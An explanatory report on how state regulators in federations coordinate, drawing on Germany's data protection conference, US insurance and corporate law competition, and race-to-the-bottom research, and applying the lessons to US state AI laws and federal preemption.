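# Coordinating state regulators in a federation: the record and what it means for US state AI laws

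## Why do several state regulators end up overseeing the same company?

A federation is a country whose constitution divides power between a common government and territorial units, called states in the United States and Länder (singular Land) in Germany. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), neither level can change this division alone, and both act directly on citizens. In a unitary country, the central legislature can usually take back authority it has given to regions, even strong ones.

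In a federation, both levels of government act directly on companies. An insurer with customers in thirty US states answers to thirty insurance regulators that do the same job, because each regulator's authority covers only one state. Germany's data protection authorities, US insurance commissioners and US state securities regulators have overseen companies in parallel like this for decades.

AI is becoming another such field. Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology companies, reported in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that legislators introduced AI bills in nearly every state with an active session in 2026. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Donald Trump warned them not to.

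### Making, interpreting and enforcing a rule

A state can regulate a company by making rules, interpreting them or enforcing them. Its legislature makes the rules. Its officials interpret them by deciding what general wording requires of a particular practice, and enforce them by investigating, ordering changes and imposing fines. Courts make the final decision on what a law means, but the regulator usually interprets it first, and a company that wants to avoid a dispute will tend to follow that interpretation even if a judge would have disagreed. A federation can assign each of these three jobs to the federal government or to the states.

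The United States and Germany divide lawmaking and administration differently. Gunlicks, in *German Federalism and Recent Reform Efforts*, describes a US model in which the federal government and the states each have their own political and administrative responsibilities and their own revenue. The Tenth Amendment, reproduced in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor denies to the states. In Germany, the federal level makes most of the laws and the Länder (states) generally administer them. According to the Forum of Federations, an international organisation concerned with federal government, the German federation is strictly forbidden to carry out a Land's law.

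The two countries differ in tendency. *State Autonomy in Germany and the United States* (Halberstam and Hills, 2001) points out that both have mechanisms through which states can implement federal law or resist doing so.

German data protection is an extreme case of one rule in many hands. The main text, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes from the European Union, and a federal statute fills in details. Martini and Botta (2022), in *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht*, count eighteen authorities that apply it. There are more authorities than Länder because Bavaria has one for business and another for public bodies, and because the federation has its own commissioner, the BfDI, who supervises mainly federal public bodies and telecommunications companies. Other businesses fall to the Land authorities. With few exceptions, a private company therefore meets the same legal text in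 Hamburg and in Munich. (Public bodies do not: Martini and Botta find more than eighteen sets of rules for them.)

State regulators can differ in how they read the same text and in their capacity to act on it. When a dispute arose over the cameras in Tesla's cars, Baden-Württemberg's commissioner condemned recording without a specific reason as unlawful. But Tesla's German factory is in Brandenburg, and the commissioner there did not have the staff to pursue the matter.

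States do almost all insurance regulation in the US. Each legislature writes its own insurance code, and each state's regulator interprets and enforces it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *States maintain iron grip on insurance regulation*, the Supreme Court opened the way to federal oversight in 1944, but a year later Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which in effect gave control to the states. State securities regulators also apply separate state statutes, but they share oversight with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission.

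State AI laws differ in both their text and who enforces them. New York divides the work between two bodies under its RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, as each state's law defines them). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services registers developers and will oversee incident reporting, while a new unit under the attorney general enforces the law. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) described that unit's purpose more broadly, as protecting residents' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI. While an insurance commissioner knows whom to consult in another state, an official in New York's registration office may first have to find out whether the counterpart there is a financial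 regulator, an attorney general or somebody else.

| Field | Who makes the rule | Who interprets it first | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German data protection, for business | The EU, with federal additions | Mostly the Land authorities | Mostly the Land authorities |
| US insurance | Each state legislature | Each state's insurance regulator | Each state's insurance regulator |
| US securities | Each state legislature, alongside Congress | State and federal regulators | State and federal regulators |
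| US state AI laws | Each state legislature | The body that each law designates | The body that each law designates |

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation, or a patchwork, means that states' rules or decisions differ enough that a company must treat the same conduct differently from state to state. Complaints about fragmentation often treat three burdens with different causes as one. One of these burdens, duplicate work, can arise even where the rules are identical.

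Regulators duplicate work when several of them check the same facts. In *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), ten proposals for modernising German data protection supervision, Hesse's data protection authority calls parallel examinations of similar or identical facts a major inefficiency of the present system. The company explains the same software to one office after another, and each office spends staff time on the same analysis, though all of them may reach the same answer.

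States can impose different duties on the same company. New York will require large frontier developers to register and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois, as Jones notes, has passed a law that requires independent audits of certain large developers. A company covered by both laws can comply with both by registering, reporting incidents and paying for the audit. Its costs grow with each state that adds a duty, though it can limit them by building one compliance programme around the strictest version of each rule.

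Contradictory duties are the hardest for a company to handle, because obeying one regulator means disobeying another. German employers came close to facing such duties over works councils, which employees elect to represent them. A works council handles personal data about staff, and the GDPR makes a "controller" responsible for such data. Martini and Botta recount that Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority regarded the council itself as a controller, while Bavaria's authority for business did not. The federal legislature later passed a provision on this, but Martini and Botta thought it an open question whether that had ended the dispute.

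Even here, a single company seldom faced both answers at once, because German law assigns a company with sites in several Länder to the authority at its main establishment. But its business partners and competitors may come under other authorities, so two firms that work together could get opposite advice about the same practice.

Outright contradictions seem to be much rarer than the complaints suggest. Jones lists varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards in state AI laws, and warns of higher costs and legal uncertainty, but does not name any two laws that a developer could not obey at the same time. The Hessian authority goes further and rejects as untrue the charge that German authorities assess the law differently and so burden business with contradictory requirements. This denial is too strong, given the works council dispute. Both the authority and the trade association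 have an interest in the matter, since the authority is defending its own place in a federal system and the association wants a single national approach.

### Tools of coordination, from weakest to strongest

Regulators who want to reduce these burdens usually begin by forming a coordination body, a standing association of regulators from different states that agrees on common rules, guidance or procedures. The oldest considered here is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), founded in 1871. The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories govern it. State securities regulators have the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which also includes regulators from Canadian provinces. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities have the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK).

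Such bodies work towards convergence, the movement of separate states' rules or practice towards the same content without federal compulsion. They and their members have a range of tools, and federal law stands at the far end of it:

1. Information sharing: regulators pass reports and findings to one another, and each still decides alone.
2. Joint guidance: regulators publish a common reading of the law, from which any of them may still depart.
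3. Model law: experts or officials draft a text for many states to adopt, and it binds nobody until a state enacts it.
4. Accreditation: peers certify that a state's regulator meets common standards, so that other states can rely on its work.
5. Lead authority: one regulator handles a company or case on behalf of several.
6. Mutual recognition: an approval or assessment by one state's regulator counts in the others.
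7. Interstate compact: US states sign a contract and enact it as law in each, and the contract can create a joint agency.
8. Binding majority vote: regulators decide together, and those who lose the vote must follow the result.
9. Federal law: the national legislature sets one rule for every state.

The ranking is roughly by how much a disagreeing state has to give up. It is only rough because a detailed compact can bind a state more tightly than a majority vote on a narrow question. Near the weak end, Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have. No state would have to change its law or accept another state's judgement.

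The Hessian authority's proposals go much further. Under its "one for all" principle, one competent authority's examination of a case would be binding throughout Germany. It also wants the DSK's majority decisions to bind the members. The DSK already votes, by simple majority on most matters and by two thirds on formal resolutions, but the results do not currently bind members. The EU has a precedent for binding decisions, since the European Data Protection Board can issue one when national data protection authorities cannot agree on a case.

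A coordination tool helps only if it addresses the task that states carry out differently, such as writing the law or interpreting it. A model law would do little for German companies, because their problem is that eighteen authorities interpret the same law differently. Joint guidance or a binding vote addresses that directly. US state AI laws differ mainly in their texts, so a lead authority could spare a developer some duplicate inspections but could not remove an Illinois audit requirement or replace it with New York's. Only state legislatures or Congress can align the texts.

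Congress may do so through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Preemption rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists banking and securities, two industries related to insurance, among those that preemptive federal statutes shape. It reports that supporters usually cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise concentrated in federal agencies. Opponents value states' chance to experiment, the closer accountability of state and local officials, and the role of state courts in compensating people whom federal rules fail to protect.

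Two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, have drafted an AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

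### Three tests of whether coordination works

A coordination body can hold meetings and draft model laws for a century and still achieve little. Coordination in data protection, insurance, securities and AI is better compared by whether the rules became consistent, whether standards were maintained, and whether the states kept their authority.

For a company, consistency means that the same conduct has the same consequences in each state. That depends on how regulators apply the law as well as on its wording. Two states may enact the same sentence and interpret it differently, as the German example shows. Regulators who talk to each other may also treat a company's conduct alike even when their states' statutes differ.

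The question about standards is needed because fifty states can converge on a weak rule as easily as on a strong one. The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which states competing for businesses that can relocate keep weakening their rules until all of them have weaker rules than they would choose together. Competition does not always have this effect. The question should also cover enforcement, because a strict law offers little protection if the office in charge of it has no staff to open cases.

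A federation can centralise the enforcement of a law or the power to make it. If Germany moved the supervision of business to the BfDI, companies would remain under the same law, but the BfDI would interpret and enforce it instead of the Länder. If Congress preempted state AI laws, the states would lose the power to make the rules, though a federal statute could still leave them a part in enforcement. Preemption might well produce consistency faster than any association of regulators could. Its effect on standards would depend on whether Congress replaced the state laws with a stricter rule, a weaker one, or, for some years, no rule at all.

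## When does competition between states weaken rules, and when does it strengthen them?

Competition between states tends to weaken a rule that a company can escape by moving. If the rule applies wherever the company has customers, moving doesn't help the company escape it, and one large state with a strict rule may raise standards elsewhere. Economists and lawyers developed most of this argument by studying town budgets, company law and pollution, long before states had AI laws.

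### Choosing a town and choosing a company law

The case for competition starts from the fact that governments cannot easily find out how much people want a public service. Residents have a reason to understate their wishes and hope that others will pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that moving between towns can solve this problem. Families that want good schools move to towns that tax and spend for them, families with other priorities move elsewhere, and each move reveals a preference much as a purchase does.

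The result depends on generous assumptions. People move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't need to live near a job. Each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and its services don't affect its neighbours. Tiebout later relaxed the assumption about neighbours, accepting that poor law enforcement in one town harms the next and that towns may need to provide some services jointly. He also thought the argument was weaker for states than for towns.

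A company can switch to another state's company law far more easily than a family can move to another town. Under a US principle called the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. Most large listed companies have chosen Delaware. Their fees supplied an average of 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to Romano's *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014).

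The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose where a company incorporates, so Delaware wins business by favouring managers over shareholders. He called the result a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers who choose a law that is bad for shareholders put their own jobs at risk. Their company's share price falls and its capital costs more, until it fails or a buyer takes it over and replaces them. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore look for law that is good for shareholders, and states compete to supply it. As Romano points out, Cary and Winter agreed that companies can move cheaply and that states compete for their fees, but disagreed about whose preferences decide where a company incorporates.

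In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) took a position between the two. They expected competition to work well where managers and shareholders want the same thing, and badly where a rule moves value from one group to the other. Their main example was takeover law, which is also the weak point in Winter's argument. Winter relied on the threat of a takeover to discipline managers, but a state can attract managers by making takeovers harder.

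### The race as a game between two states

Suppose two states, East and West, each choose a strict or a lax rule. The strict rule protects a state's residents from harm worth 3 (say, $3 million a year). It covers local firms too, so it keeps this value even if one company leaves. A mobile company brings jobs and taxes worth 10. The company puts all its operations in the state with the laxer rule, or half in each if the rules are the same. In each cell of the table, East's result comes first.

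| | West is strict | West is lax |
|---|---|---|
| East is strict | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| East is lax | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

East does better by being lax whatever West does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if West is strict, and 5 instead of 3 if West is lax. West faces the same choice, so both end up lax with 5 each, although each would have had 8 if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

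Competition weakens rules when a state gains more from the investment it attracts than it loses in protection. If a state that undercuts its rival gains investment worth 5 and gives up protection worth 3, it benefits from weakening its rules. If residents valued that protection at 6, each state would stay strict whatever the other did.

The law professor Richard Revesz doubted that such games describe environmental regulation in general. His 1997 paper, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restated a challenge first published in 1992. He argued that states competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and that competition among sellers is usually thought desirable. He also drew on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which jurisdictions set a tax on capital and an environmental standard, weighing cleaner air against the higher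 wages that new investment brings. In the model, competing jurisdictions tax capital just enough to cover the public services it uses, and they choose the standard that is best for society.

The game gives a different answer because it has only two players, who compete for a fixed prize in only one way. Revesz accepted that states' influence on one another can make rules too lax, but thought it equally plausible that it would make them too strict. A company can use market power to obtain a lax standard, while a state can use it to impose an excessive one.

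Revesz also argued that a federal minimum would not end the competition, because states would compete through taxes or other rules instead. In the example, a federal ban on the lax rule would raise both states from 5 to 8. But if they then outbid each other with tax breaks, each could give away the whole 5 that the company brings and keep only the 3 from protection.

Pollution that crosses state borders is a separate problem, and Revesz saw a compelling case for federal action on it. Adler (2013) likewise expected competition to improve policy only if states cannot shift the burdens of their choices onto others.

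### When the rule follows the customer

The outcome changes if the company must obey East's rule whenever it serves a customer in East, even from an office in West. Moving no longer frees it from that rule, so the rules give it no reason to move, and it keeps half its operations in each state.

| | West is strict | West is lax |
|---|---|---|
| East is strict | 8, 8 | 8, 5 |
| East is lax | 5, 8 | 5, 5 |

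East now gains 3 by being strict whatever West does. A lax rule costs it protection and attracts no investment in return.

The company still has to decide what to offer customers in a lax state. Let S be the cost of building and running a separate version for the strict state, and let E be the extra cost of applying the strict rule to customers elsewhere, whose states do not demand it. The company applies the strictest rule everywhere when

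S > E.

A company with 100 million customers, 12 million of them in a strict state, might face a rule there that costs 50 cents per customer to follow. Extending the rule to the other 88 million would cost $44 million. If a separate version of the service would cost $60 million, the company would follow the strict rule nationwide. If its software can detect a customer's location and a separate version would cost only $20 million, it would run two versions.

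The effect of competition also depends on whether compliance costs rise with the number of users. A product safety test costs about the same however many people use the product. Once a company has paid for the test to satisfy one state, using it to satisfy another adds almost nothing to the company's costs.

The inequality also assumes that a strictest version exists and that the company wants to stay in the strict state. If one state requires a company to delete records after a month and another requires it to keep them for a year, no single version satisfies both, so the company needs two versions whatever they cost. A company may also choose to leave the strict state. Complying for that state's 12 million customers costs $6 million, but with S at $60 million, the least expensive way to stay is to comply nationwide, which costs $50 million in total. A company that earns less than $50 million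 in the state does better to withdraw. Small states therefore have much less power to set a national standard than large ones.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the upward pressure from a large, strict market the "California effect", after California's car emission standards. His account includes politics as well as production costs. Companies that already meet a strict rule gain if their competitors have to meet it too, so they may support it elsewhere. The car example depended on market power and also on federal law, which let California set its own standards and later let other states adopt them.

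Anu Bradford, a law professor, extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford's conditions are a large market, regulators with the capacity to enforce, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product or practice that is costly to divide between markets. Consumers meet the fourth condition far better than capital, which can move more easily. The fifth condition is equivalent to S > E.

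### Has competition made Delaware's law better or worse?

Delaware is a good test because its corporate law applies to companies incorporated there, and a company can reincorporate without moving any employees. Several researchers have compared firms by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, found that Delaware firms were worth significantly more than similar firms incorporated elsewhere. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined the method and found a premium only among small firms, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger firms, which made up 98% of the sample by size, had no premium in any year up to 2002.

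Later work has not settled the question. Francis (2015), in *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?*, reported evidence suggesting that incorporating in Delaware lowers firm value. Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada, known for its lax corporate law, hurts share prices.

Bebchuk and colleagues gave two reasons why even a stable premium would not settle the argument. Firms choose where to incorporate, so Delaware firms may differ from others in ways that affect their value. A comparison between states also cannot measure an effect that competition has on all of them. In the two-state game, a researcher who compared East with West after both had turned lax would find no difference, although each had lost 3.

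Delaware recently changed its corporate law under pressure from competing states. In early 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and several companies left for Nevada or Texas. Lower fees were another reason for some of them to leave. TripAdvisor paid about $250,725 a year in Delaware, compared with $500 in Nevada, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit* (2025). Delaware's governor asked for a bill to keep companies in the state, and the resulting law, SB 21, was signed 36 days after it was introduced, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law*. Spotlight Delaware (2025) reported that its main sponsor expected it to "dramatically stem the tide" of companies considering leaving.

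SB 21 relaxed a safeguard against self-dealing. Courts used to strictly review any deal between a company and its controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. For most such deals, one of the two approvals is now enough. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2026.

Studies disagree on whether the change harmed investors. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere, on and around the first trading day after the announcement. The Delaware companies' shares fell by 1.4% relative to the others, a loss of about $700 billion, and shares in those with powerful shareholders fell further. Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at a consultancy, found no discernible effect among S&P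 500 companies over the five weeks up to the signing (*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

Khoo and Tallarita's study has the stronger design because it controlled for company size, profitability and debt, while Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff acknowledged that theirs lacked the usual controls. Companies with powerful shareholders also lost more, which fits the explanation that investors feared self-dealing. Still, share prices reflect what investors expected in the law's first days, and the law's actual effects may differ.

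Companies have continued to leave Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 2026, twelve of them in the last six months. That is few compared with the roughly 3,600 US-based listed companies of that size. Among companies newly listed in the first half of 2026, 87% chose Delaware, but they accounted for only 7% of the total value because SpaceX chose Texas. A state that depends on fees from companies incorporated there may react to the threat of an exodus long before one happens.

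### Do states copy each other's lax environmental enforcement?

Political scientists have tested for a race to the bottom more directly by asking whether a state's regulators respond to what regulators in competing states do. If there is such a race, a state would relax its regulation when it is stricter than its competitors, but would not tighten it when they are stricter.

Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states enforcing surface mining rules followed laxer competitors but not stricter ones. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used annual figures from 1985 to 2000 on how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. States clearly responded to their economic competitors, but they followed both stricter and laxer ones. An earlier study by Fredriksson and Millimet measured what manufacturers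 spend on reducing pollution and found that states responded only to stricter competitors, which looks more like a race to the top.

The results may be mixed because only some states are vulnerable to competition. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky tested whether states with small, slow-growing or polluting economies, or with many mobile industries, were more susceptible. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest.

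Newer studies give more support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition drove the spread of state laws that forbid environmental agencies to go beyond federal requirements. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern. This result deserves considerable weight because Konisky had earlier found otherwise over a shorter period.

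States may also relax rules for little gain. For *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Engel (1997) surveyed state regulators and reviewed research on where industries locate. Many states loosened environmental standards to attract or keep companies, although the standards had little influence on where companies located. A company's threat to leave can therefore work even if it would have stayed.

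The states in these studies were mostly enforcing federal laws and were bound by federal minimum standards, so the results cannot show how far states would weaken their rules without those minimums. Enforcement figures are also ambiguous, because fewer penalties can mean a weaker regulator or better-behaved companies. Even proof that states had relaxed regulation would not establish that they had relaxed it too far, because Revesz could reply that residents preferred the jobs.

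### Which AI rules are exposed to a race?

How easily competition between states can weaken an AI law depends first on which companies the law covers. Duties on developers, such as safety reports and audits, are fairly safe if they apply to anyone who offers a model to the state's residents. A developer that moved its headquarters from California to Texas would still have to follow such a law in California as long as it served customers there. If the law applied only to developers with an office or a training site in the state, they could avoid it by moving those sites elsewhere.

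Such duties may spread upwards instead. Training a separate model for one state would be extremely expensive (S is large), whereas an audit like the one Illinois requires costs much the same whether the model serves one state or fifty (E is small). The main weakness is political, because a developer can threaten to move jobs elsewhere. Engel's survey suggests that legislators may give in even if leaving would not free the company from the rule.

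Competition between states affects duties on deployers, the companies that use AI systems on people, differently. A hospital or landlord cannot easily move away from its patients or tenants, which limits the race to weaken rules. But it can switch off an AI tool in one state and keep using it elsewhere, so S is small and the strict rule may have no effect outside that state. A patchwork of state rules is more likely. The race is a greater risk with employers than with hospitals, because a company that objects to rules on AI in hiring can sometimes put the jobs in another state.

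Competition for data centres is the closest match to the original game. A data centre can serve customers across the country, but only the state where it is built gets the construction work and the taxes. States can bid for it with tax breaks or looser rules on power and water. Residents who dislike the noise or the effect on electricity prices oppose these offers, as in the version of the game where protection is worth 6.

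Competition between states need not weaken safety duties on AI models, since a model that runs in Ohio can still be subject to New York's law when it serves New Yorkers. Where location does decide which rule applies, companies have taken advantage of it. Life insurers, for example, moved liabilities to captive reinsurers, which are subsidiaries they set up under lighter rules. An AI developer planning a large data centre could still make the investment conditional on a weaker safety bill.

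A liability shield, a law that protects companies from lawsuits, only helps a company if the court applies that state's law. US courts often apply the law of the state where the injury happened or the state with the closest connection to the dispute. When they do, moving to a state with a shield gives a developer little protection against lawsuits from people injured in other states. For disputes with its customers, though, a company may be able to choose a favourable state's law in its terms of service.

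If a home state's liability shield protected a company from claims by victims in other states, the home state would gain the investment while other states bore part of the harm. Romano's defence of competition in company law would not apply, because it assumes that managers and shareholders bear nearly all the costs.

### Can one large state set policy for the rest?

The California effect raises the opposite worry. In the earlier example, the strict state's customers account for $6 million of a $50 million compliance cost. The other $44 million comes from serving customers elsewhere, who had no vote on the rule. If they value the protection at more than 50 cents each, they gain from a law their own legislators did not pass. If they value it at less, they get higher prices or worse service in exchange for protection they would not have chosen.

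Legislators in the large state have little reason to consider these costs, just as an upwind state has little reason to consider pollution that drifts away. In this case, Revesz's reasoning about states with market power suggests a federal maximum on how strict state rules can be, whereas a race to the bottom calls for a federal minimum. People who cite both dangers to support preemption are therefore asking for two different federal laws, unless Congress sets a single standard that serves as both minimum and maximum.

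The large state's power is limited, because other states can add stricter duties and a company can offer a different version elsewhere if that is cheap. But other states cannot free a company's customers from a rule the company has decided to apply everywhere.

Company law has a similar imbalance, but it doesn't depend on a large market. Delaware has only about a million residents, yet its legislature writes the company law for most of the country's large listed companies, because their managers and shareholders chose to incorporate there.

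## How do Germany's 18 data protection authorities agree on a common position?

Germany's data protection authorities coordinate how they interpret the law through the DSK. Its members seek consensus and vote when they cannot reach it, but a member with serious objections may depart from the result. Martini and Botta describe the DSK as an informal body. No statute regulates its work, and it has no permanent staff.

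### Who the members are and whom they supervise

The DSK has eighteen members, the BfDI and the Land authorities, but only seventeen votes. The federation has one vote and so does each Land, so Bavaria's two authorities share one.

The GDPR requires every data protection authority to act with complete independence, so its head may neither seek nor accept instructions, even from a minister, on how to decide a case. Land governments used to oversee the German authorities that supervised businesses. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, partly because a Land government might favour companies that matter to the local economy. Independence therefore removes one possible cause of a race to the bottom, because a government cannot order the commissioner to be lenient with a large employer.

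Under section 40 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the authority at a company's main establishment supervises all its German sites. The main establishment is normally the head office, unless another site makes the decisions about data. A retailer run from Cologne deals with North Rhine-Westphalia's commissioner, even about its shops in Munich. If two authorities both claim a case, or both decline it, all the authorities decide together which one takes it.

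As the works council dispute showed, two companies can still get different answers. The GDPR has a procedure for aligning authorities' decisions about one company that operates across EU borders, but none for decisions about different companies that do similar things, as North Rhine-Westphalia's commissioner (LDI NRW) told the Land's parliament in a *Stellungnahme der Landesbeauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2024). Inside Germany, the job of aligning those decisions falls to the DSK.

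### From working group to published position

A common position usually begins in a working group. The DSK has groups on subjects such as business, technology and public administration. Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2023), the groups divide work along the same lines as the European Data Protection Board's expert groups. A DSK member chairs each group for four years. The groups meet in private, decide by simple majority and send their minutes to all members but do not publish them.

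The chair of the DSK changes every January, in principle in alphabetical order of the Länder with the federation first. The chair invites the members two months before a regular conference. Members can propose items until four weeks before it, each with a description and a goal or draft decision. Their deputies then hold a preparatory meeting. The conference normally votes without debate on items where the deputies agree. Where they disagree, the deputies try to draft alternative versions.

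The rules provide for only two regular conferences a year, which is no longer enough. According to LDI NRW, the authorities also hold about three more full-day conferences, a weekly one-hour video call and an annual weekend retreat for their heads. Between meetings, the DSK votes in writing. Any member can start a vote by submitting a draft, and members that do not reply count as abstaining.

Most decisions need a simple majority, and abstentions do not count towards it. A formal resolution, which is a public statement on data protection policy, needs a two-thirds majority, or twelve of the seventeen votes. Under the published rules, a resolution is therefore harder to pass than a decision on what the law requires of companies. The members can change these voting rules only unanimously, so a single Land can stop them from doing so.

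The DSK's *Protokoll* (2026), the minutes of a January 2026 meeting, shows how the members adopted revised guidance on what landlords may ask prospective tenants. North Rhine-Westphalia presented the draft, which a working group had amended after consulting associations. Lower Saxony opposed one of the amendments, and Berlin and Saxony had doubts about another. The members dropped the one Berlin and Saxony doubted and adopted the rest by fifteen votes to one, with one abstention. Lower Saxony asked for a footnote recording its dissent.

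The other nine recorded votes at that meeting were unanimous, but eight of them approved the agenda, postponed an item or assigned a task. Only one settled the content of a public statement. A count of unanimous votes therefore makes the authorities look more united than they are on difficult questions.

### How a dissenter can opt out

Under the published rules, members that cannot reach consensus "should" accept the majority's decision. The DSK's *Geschäftsordnung* (2021) already contained this sentence. A member in the minority can have its name and reasons published with the decision. The Land authorities explain in their reform paper, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026), that a member with grave reservations can opt out of a decision through an explicit, reasoned vote. Members that do not opt out base their practice on the decision.

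That acceptance has some legal force. LDI NRW cites two principles of German administrative law. An authority that has settled on a practice must treat later cases the same way, and it may not contradict its own earlier conduct. A commissioner who has accepted a DSK decision and applied it for a year therefore cannot simply drop it when an important company complains.

Hesse's commissioner (HBDI), who chaired the DSK in 2024, described a stronger rule in a *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der FDP des Landtages Nordrhein-Westfalen*. The statement quotes a September 2022 clause under which decisions on how to interpret the law need twelve votes and bind all members except those that publicly declare they will not be bound. The rules published in November 2023 neither contain this clause nor list a 2022 amendment, so the clause's status is unclear. In practice, it would change little for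 a determined dissenter, who could opt out under either version.

HBDI argued in 2024 that a statute could not require an authority to follow the DSK, because that would amount to an instruction from outside, which the GDPR forbids. In its view, an authority that accepts the DSK's rules voluntarily binds only itself. Martini and Botta disagree, arguing that the European Data Protection Board's binding decisions are compatible with the national authorities' independence because the board is also independent and every authority has a vote in it. A reformed DSK could meet the same conditions. The comparison is persuasive, but the board's power comes from the GDPR itself, and a German statute would not have that backing.

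HBDI also doubted that binding votes would achieve much. Such votes could cover abstract questions of interpretation and standard forms, but the authority in charge would still have to apply the answer to each company's facts. And if a court in one Land read the law differently, the authority there would have to follow the court.

In September 2024, the DSK's members agreed that they did not need a legal rule making their decisions binding, according to its *Protokoll zur 3. Zwischenkonferenz 2024* (2024). But by June 2026, the Land authorities were unanimously asking for binding majority decisions, at least where the law is the same nationwide. In the meantime, the federal government had announced that it wanted to concentrate supervision in the interests of business, and the Land authorities may have come to see binding votes as a smaller loss of autonomy than concentrated supervision.

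### One German position in Europe

On European questions the authorities already have a binding vote. Germany has one vote in the European Data Protection Board, and the BfDI casts it as the joint representative of all the German authorities, with a Land commissioner as deputy. Section 18 of the Federal Data Protection Act lays down how they arrive at a single position:

1. The authorities exchange information and try to agree.
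2. If they fail, the authority leading the case proposes a position. If no authority leads it, the BfDI and the deputy make the proposal together.
3. If these two disagree, the BfDI's proposal prevails, except on matters reserved to the Länder, where the deputy's does.
4. The proposal becomes the German position unless a simple majority of the federation and the Länder decides otherwise.

The German representatives must then argue for that position in the board, even if they disagree with it. A proposal stands until a majority replaces it, so disagreement among the eighteen authorities cannot by itself leave Germany without a position.

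The procedure is looser in the board's expert groups, which draft its guidelines. If there is no common position, the German members present the majority and minority views. If they cannot settle a point during a meeting, they stay neutral at first and seek clarification at home. The Land authorities report that all eighteen authorities can sometimes coordinate within 24 hours. The procedure also affects German companies, because every authority in Germany uses the board's guidelines.

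Section 18 governs only the position Germany takes in Europe. A Land commissioner who loses a vote under it still decides alone how to treat companies in their own Land.

### Nine votes to eight on Microsoft's office software

The DSK's best-known dispute concerned Microsoft Office 365, which German companies, schools and government offices use widely. One of its working groups compared the January 2020 contract terms with the GDPR's requirements for companies that handle data on behalf of others, and concluded that nobody could lawfully use the product on those terms. A draft DSK decision described the purpose as giving the authorities an agreed basis for further talks with Microsoft.

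In September 2020 the DSK endorsed the finding by nine votes to eight. A press release by some of the opponents, published by Bavaria's commissioner for public bodies (BayLfD (2020)), lists the commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Hesse and Saarland and the president of Bavaria's authority for business among those who opposed an unqualified endorsement. The authority for business, which is responsible for Microsoft's German subsidiary, was therefore outvoted.

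The split mattered to Microsoft's customers because each answers to its own authority for the software it uses. A firm in Stuttgart could read that its commissioner did not fully support the finding, while commissioners in some other Länder did. When Microsoft offered new guarantees on data transfers that November, the dissenting authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Hesse published their own assessments before the DSK had discussed them (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2020).

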